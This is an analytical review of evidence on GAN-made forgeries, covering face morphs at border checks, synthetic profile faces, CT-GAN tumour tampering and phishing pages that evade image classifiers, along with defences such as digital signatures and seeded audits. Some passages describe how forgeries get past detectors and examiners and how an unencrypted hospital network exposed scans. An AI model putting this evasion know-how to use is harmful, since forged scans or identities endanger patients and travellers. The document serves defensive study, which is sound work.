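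Retouching the morphs by hand made little difference. When people had a trusted photograph for comparison, they missed 39% of the digital morphs before retouching and 35% afterwards. Most people were apparently not relying on the flaws that the researchers removed.

Zhang and colleagues got better results in a smaller test with 90 single images. Fourteen experienced people identified about 88% correctly, compared with 64% for 42 inexperienced people. The experienced group included researchers who work on morph detection, who had probably seen many more morphs than a typical passport officer. The inexperienced group found MIPGAN-I's morphs the hardest to spot, while the experienced group had more trouble with blends. Using a GAN instead of blending may therefore help a forger fool an untrained clerk but not a specialist, although 15 images of each kind are too few to be confident.

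### Did the same images pass both checks?

Godage and colleagues came closest to a direct test of joint evasion. Before showing the morphs to people, they used a commercial recognition system to compare them with border-gate photographs, and reported high match scores. The professionals then missed 35% to 39% of the morphs, depending on whether the images were retouched or printed. Godage and colleagues don't say how many morphs passed the recognition system. If all of them did, those percentages are also the average rates at which morphs evaded both the system and one examiner. If some failed, the true rates could be lower.

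The examiners were also looking for morphs, and they rejected more than a third of the genuine pairs. No border could operate with that rejection rate, and guards who rejected far fewer genuine travellers would presumably let more morphs through.

Godage and colleagues tested the morphs on a two-image detector called Deep Feature Difference, which caught all of them and wrongly flagged only 4% to 6% of genuine photographs. So none of these morphs got past both an examiner and that detector. The paper also reports that people did worse than all four detectors it tested, but one of the four flagged every image, genuine or not.

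Zhang and colleagues tested MIPGAN on recognition software, morph detectors and people, but they report the results separately, so the number of images that passed all three tests is unknown. An earlier experiment by Ferrara and colleagues tested both border guards and recognition software, according to the survey *Face Morphing Attack Generation & Detection* (2020). Godage and colleagues report that this experiment used 44 experts, 543 other people and only 20 morphs, and that the participants failed to detect the morphs.

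The evidence that morphs can get past both software and examiners is reasonably good where the software only compares faces, but much weaker where it also looks for morphs and has a trusted photograph to work with. Godage and colleagues don't mention using a GAN, so their result doesn't show that GAN-made morphs would do as well.

### Faces of people who don't exist

A GAN can also generate a portrait of a person who doesn't exist. In 2022, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid reported that people were right only 48% of the time when they judged whether faces were real or made by StyleGAN2. A separate group who got some training, and feedback after each answer, reached 59%.

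In *Training human super-recognisers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) used faces generated by the newer StyleGAN3. They compared people of typical ability with super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Some participants in each group first had about five minutes of training that pointed out flaws such as missing teeth and blurring where hair meets skin.

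Without training, super-recognisers were no better than chance at spotting AI-generated faces, and typical viewers were significantly worse than chance, according to The Royal Society's *'Super-recognisers' could be trained to better spot AI-generated faces*. ScienceAlert reports that after training, super-recognisers scored 64% and typical viewers 51%.

People who saw no difference between real and GAN faces would be right about half the time. The typical viewers scored below that, so they must have been responding to something in the faces but drawing the wrong conclusion from it, perhaps because GAN faces can look more "real" than photographs. Five minutes of training seems to have corrected their mistaken idea of what a fake looks like without giving them a useful ability to spot one.

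Training helped both groups by a similar amount, so super-recognisers kept their lead. Gray and colleagues infer that super-recognisers use cues other than the flaws taught in the training. This is encouraging because future generators may not leave the same flaws. The University of Reading's *Five minutes of training could help you spot fake AI faces* notes that the researchers have not yet tested whether the benefit lasts.

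Other studies also find that ability varies and that training can help. BBC Science Focus' *Even experts can't tell if these faces are AI-generated or not* reports that 36 super-recognisers were better at spotting AI faces than 89 other people. University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* describes an experiment in which researchers told people about general differences, for example that AI faces tend to look less emotional. Everyone improved, and the best performers were nearly perfect. The choice of faces may explain much of the gap between their scores and 64%, since StyleGAN3 faces are harder to spot than those from older software.

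An ordinary synthetic face is not an adversarial example, because nobody designed it to mislead a particular classifier. A portrait on a fake profile can deceive everyone who sees it and still be easy for a tamper detector to flag.

A GAN-generated face is an adversarial example if someone found it by searching the generator's outputs for a face that a synthetic-image detector accepts as real. The viewer results above may not hold for such faces, because the search might favour odd-looking ones. To test whether the faces fool both detectors and people, a study would have to show people the faces that the search found.

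### Warnings, practice and individual skill

Warning people about forgeries helps with faces, as it did with tumours added to lung scans. Godage and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Robertson and colleagues in which 28 people who knew nothing about morphing compared pairs of faces and accepted an even blend of two faces as a match 68% of the time. Another 42 people, who got a warning and some tips, had an error rate of 21% on morphs. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because Godage and colleagues also give 32% as the error rate in the first experiment.

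The evidence on practice is harder to interpret. In Godage and colleagues' first test, average scores rose steadily over the four blocks of 100 pairs, from 57.5% to 69.5%, which they take as a sign that training would work. But participants saw their score after each block, and the test included so many morphs that anyone who became more suspicious would have scored higher without getting better at telling morphs from genuine photos. Some of the mammogram readers became similarly more suspicious after training. The morph test also reused the same 48 people's faces, so participants may have come to recognise them.

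Godage and colleagues found that the length of an examiner's previous training in face comparison or document examination made no significant difference to the score. *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, Biometric Update's report on the 2026 workshop, says in a subheading that morphs and face recognition improve with training, "but not border guards". That may be too pessimistic as a general rule, given the gains with synthetic faces.

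Differences between individuals were larger than almost any effect of training. Scores in the first morph test ranged from 19.75% to 99.5%. Some of that range reflects how suspicious people were, but nobody could reach 99.5% by calling everything a morph. Among face-comparison experts, the lowest score was 23.75%, and 12 of the 44 scored above 90%. The mammogram readers also varied widely. An agency that wants good examiners would probably learn more from testing each of them on a balanced set of real and fake images than from their job titles or years of service.

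## Security tests and recorded incidents

Scammers and spammers have used GAN-made faces on thousands of social media accounts, and phishing pages regularly get past commercial detectors. There is little evidence of more sophisticated attacks. A 2022 search of a large database of AI incidents found no real attack that used adversarial examples, whether or not a GAN had made them. Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, since nobody would report a forged scan they believed was real.

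### A test on a working hospital network

With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues tested whether an outsider could access the scans on its network. They intercepted a scan of a medical dummy on the active network and found that the traffic was readable. They write in the abstract that they "intercepted and manipulated" scans, but they describe only the interception in their account of the test. The test showed that an outsider could access scans, but it did not show that a patient's diagnosis had been altered.

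The hospital was probably not unusual in leaving this internal traffic unencrypted. Its software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told Mirsky and colleagues in 2019 that its hospitals didn't encrypt the traffic because doing so was "not common practice". This was only one supplier's answer, and hospitals may have improved since.

The CT-GAN forgeries that fooled radiologists had not passed through this network. Mirsky and colleagues therefore demonstrated two parts of an attack separately, and it remains unclear how often a forged scan would go unnoticed in a real hospital's routine. For example, a technician who saw the original on the scanner's screen might remember that it looked different.

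### How a digital signature would expose a change

Encryption stops outsiders from reading scans as they cross a network. A digital signature shows whether someone has altered a file in storage, which this encryption doesn't do.

The scanner calculates a fingerprint, a short code that depends on every number in the file. It then uses a secret key to turn the fingerprint into a signature, which it stores with the scan. When a radiologist opens the file, the viewing software recalculates the fingerprint and uses a matching public key to check it against the signature. If someone has added a tumour, or changed even one point in the scan, the fingerprints no longer match. The forger can calculate a new fingerprint but can't sign it without the secret key.

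A signature check doesn't depend on how realistic the forgery looks or which generator made it, so it avoids the main weakness of tamper detectors. However, it covers only changes made after signing, so an attacker who controls the scanner could make it sign a false image. The viewing software must also check the signature and warn the radiologist if it is missing. Legitimate processing, such as compression, can change a file too, so the hospital needs a trusted way to sign the new version.

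Mirsky and colleagues call digital signatures the best way to detect their attack. The standard file format for medical scans already supports them, and some suppliers offered the feature in 2019, but the team had not seen any hospital use it. This was a remark rather than a survey result, so it can't be used to estimate how many hospitals sign their scans today.

They also considered watermarks, faint hidden signals that tampering with an image would damage. They found no medical product that used them, possibly because a watermark adds noise to a scan that doctors need to read.

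### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database collects media reports and public submissions about harm involving AI. By March 2026 it held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched it in August 2022, when it held just over 1,600 reports, for their paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022). They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". In their slides for a 2023 conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues wrote that they could not find evidence of any real incident stemming from adversarial examples.

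A search for two terms could easily miss a case, since a journalist writing about a fooled camera might use neither. The database has also more than tripled since then.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 319 incidents from 2011 to 2024 that affected companies selling AI products. Model theft and adversarial examples made up less than 10% of these incidents. In the study's sample of academic security papers, these two topics and the poisoning of training data accounted for more than half. According to the study, the incident database favours newsworthy incidents, and technical attacks may go unreported because a company quietly fixes the problem or never notices the attacker.

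Even a reported incident may lack the details needed to classify it. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse et al. collected 32 AI security incidents and found that public accounts often left out crucial information about the company and the AI system.

Incident labels can also be misleading. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, files under "Adversarial Example" a case in which two people in China got past a face-recognition check on a local government's tax system. MITRE (2023), a US non-profit organisation, calls what appears to be the same case an "adversarial attack". Neither mentions a GAN or a perturbation designed to mislead the software, and neither says whether a person reviewed the images.

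MITRE also runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, but not all its case studies describe crimes. Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, describes one in which a biometrics company's security team passed an identity check in a test environment. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, mostly from ATLAS, and notes that academics carried out some of the attacks without malice. Such exercises can show that an attack works, but they are not evidence that criminals use it.

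The table sorts five of the better-documented cases by what the evidence supports.

| Case | What happened | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese tax fraud, from 2018 | Two people got past face recognition and collected $77 million | Unproven, because the record doesn't say how they made the false input |
| Facebook influence network, 2019 | More than 900 accounts, pages and groups, with AI-generated profile pictures in use | Synthetic faces, with no known optimised perturbation |
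| Fake Twitter accounts, 2022 to 2024 | 1,420 accounts used GAN-made faces | Synthetic faces, with no known optimised perturbation |
| Phishing pages, July 2022 | 100 pages left a commercial detector uncertain | Probably simple evasion |
| Face-swap identity check, reported in 2025 | A security team passed the check in a test environment | Deepfake in an exercise, not an incident |

None of these is a confirmed case of a GAN-made adversarial example, so none meets the strict definition. Police forces and regulators may know of other cases that these sources don't report.

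### GAN-made faces on social media

Fake profile pictures are the best-measured use of GANs to deceive people outside the laboratory. In *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024) estimated that 0.021% to 0.044% of active Twitter accounts used a GAN-generated face as the profile picture. Their random sample contained 254,275 users who posted on 1 June 2023, so the estimate corresponds to about 53 to 112 of them. Across the whole platform, it would mean around 10,000 such accounts active each day.

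Common face-generating GANs place the eyes at the same points in every picture. Yang and colleagues used this pattern to find likely fakes and then checked them by eye. They describe the result as a lower bound because the method can miss faces from more advanced generators.

In *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024) trained their own detector because existing ones had performed poorly on pictures processed by Twitter after upload. They found 7,723 generated faces among 14,989,385 Twitter profile pictures from March 2023, or 0.052%.

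They estimated that 1.4% of the pictures the detector flagged were real and that it missed about 3% of the fakes. Removing the false alarms leaves about 7,615 fakes, and adding the missed ones raises the total to about 7,850, which is still 0.052%. But they designed the detector mainly for faces from one website, so these error rates are weak evidence of how well it detects fakes from other generators. They also left out accounts without a profile picture, which may partly explain why their percentage is higher than Yang and colleagues'.

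Yang and colleagues also studied 1,420 accounts that they and another Twitter user had identified. One group of 1,066 accounts reposted messages from the same set of accounts, and another group of 246 promoted scams. The sample wasn't random, so these numbers don't show how common each use is.

By December 2023, Twitter appeared to have suspended all 1,066 accounts in the reposting group, but only 14.9% of the rest. It isn't clear whether anyone had recognised the faces as fake, since coordinated reposting is itself suspicious.

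Ricker and colleagues suggest that generated faces are popular because they are harder to expose with a reverse image search. The search may find the source of a stolen photograph, but there is no original to find for a generated face. Such a picture can therefore get past this automated check and a casual viewer without being an adversarial example.

Ricker and colleagues also cite warnings from the FBI and Europol that criminals would use more AI-generated content. These warnings are forecasts and aren't evidence of any particular attack.

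### Why attackers may choose cheaper methods

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers rarely need the sophisticated methods that researchers study. An attacker has no reason to compute a perturbation if a cruder trick works. An imperfect defence is enough if it makes an attack not worth carrying out.

Their main evidence comes from a security company's phishing detector, which uses image classifiers to compare web pages with those of known brands. In July 2022, the detector examined hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. The researchers looked through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. Most of the 100 relied on simple changes, such as blurred, cropped or missing logos, some of which phishers have used for decades.

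Draganovic and colleagues showed unsuspecting participants real phishing pages that also came from a commercial detector's uncertain range, and the better ones deceived most people. Although these pages didn't require a GAN, they are the closest field evidence to fooling both detectors and people.

However, the way Apruzzese and colleagues chose their pages would tend to exclude the most effective attacks. A fully successful adversarial example would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would never have reached the uncertain group. They also picked the 100 pages by eye, so they could have missed faint perturbations. They admit they can't be certain how the attackers made the pages.

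Their argument also draws on the complexity of real systems. At Facebook, the software that classifies a post's content is the last of four layers of defence against spam. The earlier layers look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts and unusual behaviour, and an image that fools the classifier is of little use if the account posting it has already been blocked. A blocked attacker usually can't tell which layer was responsible, so it is hard to learn from failed attempts.

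Attacks take human effort as well as computing power, so a low query count doesn't mean that an attack took little effort. In a 2021 competition to evade seven phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-place entrant used 608. But the winners were two people who finished after 42 days, while the third-place entrant was one person who finished in 12. These dates don't measure their work exactly, because the winners spent part of that time waiting to see how others did.

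Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argues that the main expense is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious common pattern, not computing an adversarial example. A GAN helps with only part of this problem. Once trained, it can alter images with very little computation, but the images may all carry similar traces that a tamper detector can learn.

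Other work supports parts of the argument. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and found that researchers often assume attackers have more access than is usual in practice. It also found that all six kinds of attack it considered could apply to some real systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case about software that detects network intrusions, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that real incidents are lacking, so it adds no independent evidence on that point.

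The fake profile pictures are consistent with the argument that the effort required deters attackers from using GAN-made adversarial examples. A website offered an unlimited supply of GAN-made faces at the click of a button, and people running fake accounts used them, so attackers don't avoid GANs as such. If adversarial examples became as easy to produce, the argument would be much weaker.

An attacker who wants one particular patient to get a false diagnosis has more reason to use a good generator, because a crude forgery may not fool a radiologist, as the CT-GAN study found with pasted tumours. A criminal who only wants money from a hospital can hold its data for ransom without forging anything.

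### What missing records can tell us

The main objection to Apruzzese and colleagues is that the most successful attacks are the least likely to appear in any database. They concede that they could be completely sure how someone made an evasive page only by asking the attacker. In their slides, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

The lack of recorded incidents is weaker evidence that none occurred when incidents are hard to discover. Phishing victims often notice that money is missing, even if they never learn why the software failed. Forged scans could be harder to recognise afterwards. If someone erased a tumour from a scan, the hospital might later conclude that a radiologist had missed it. If someone added a tumour and a biopsy found nothing, the scan might look like an ordinary false alarm.

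There may be no established way to investigate or report a case. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists input manipulation among the AI incidents that lack clear methods of detection and attribution. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* reports that 36% of the 264 AI companies it covered had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities.

If each forged scan had a 5% chance of appearing in a public record, independently of the others, the chance that none of 58 forgeries would appear would be 0.95⁵⁸, or about 5%. An empty record would therefore be quite surprising if there had been many more than 58 forgeries, but it doesn't rule out a few dozen. If each forgery had a 50% chance of appearing, even five would probably leave at least one record. If the chance were 1%, nearly 300 could plausibly leave none.

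The same calculation shows that an empty incident record is as compatible with no hidden attacks as with dozens, so anyone who believes that hidden attacks are common needs other evidence.

### What an audit could rule out

A hospital could get better evidence by checking old scans. For example, it might pick 1,000 at random from the 100,000 it made in a year, compare each with a trusted copy of the original, and find no forgeries.

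If a share p of all scans were forged, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.3%. The audit therefore rules out any rate above about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. Dividing 3 by the number of scans checked gives approximately the same limit. As many as 300 of the year's 100,000 scans could still be forged.

This assumes that the audit would recognise every forgery in the sample. A comparison with a trusted copy might come close, but many hospitals would have to rely on tamper detectors or radiologists. They could measure how well these methods work by running a seeded test, in which someone adds known forgeries to the sample and counts how many the auditors find. Staff should keep these test files separate from patients' care.

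If the auditors find only half of the seeded forgeries, the highest plausible rate of forgeries roughly doubles. The table shows what they could conclude in each case if they found no other forgeries among the 1,000 scans.

| Share of seeded forgeries found | Highest plausible rate of forgery | Forgeries per 100,000 scans |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30% | 300 |
| 80% | 0.37% | 370 |
| 50% | 0.60% | 600 |
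| 7% | 4.5% | 4,500 |

The last row uses the CT-GAN study's result for forewarned radiologists, who identified only 2 of 30 spots where a tumour had been removed. If a hospital's auditors did no better, a clean audit would be very weak evidence that no tumours had been removed from its scans.

The share found is uncertain. If auditors find 40 of 50 seeded forgeries (80%), their true detection rate could be as low as about 68%, which would raise the limit from 0.37% to 0.44%. The seeded forgeries also need to resemble those a real attacker would use, because a tamper detector may miss forgeries from an unfamiliar generator. A passport office could run a similar test by adding morphs to its ordinary workload, which would show how examiners perform when they don't expect most of the photographs to be fake.

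Random audits are poorly suited to rare, targeted attacks. If only one of the year's 100,000 scans is forged, a sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of missing it. Ruling out a forgery rate above one in 100,000 would require auditing about 300,000 scans and finding no forgeries, even with a perfect check.

A hospital looking for such an attack would be more likely to find a forgery if it started with suspicious cases, such as a large tumour that a biopsy couldn't find. However, this wouldn't show how common forgeries are among all scans. If scanners signed their images, software could check every file, and the hospital wouldn't need to rely on a sample.
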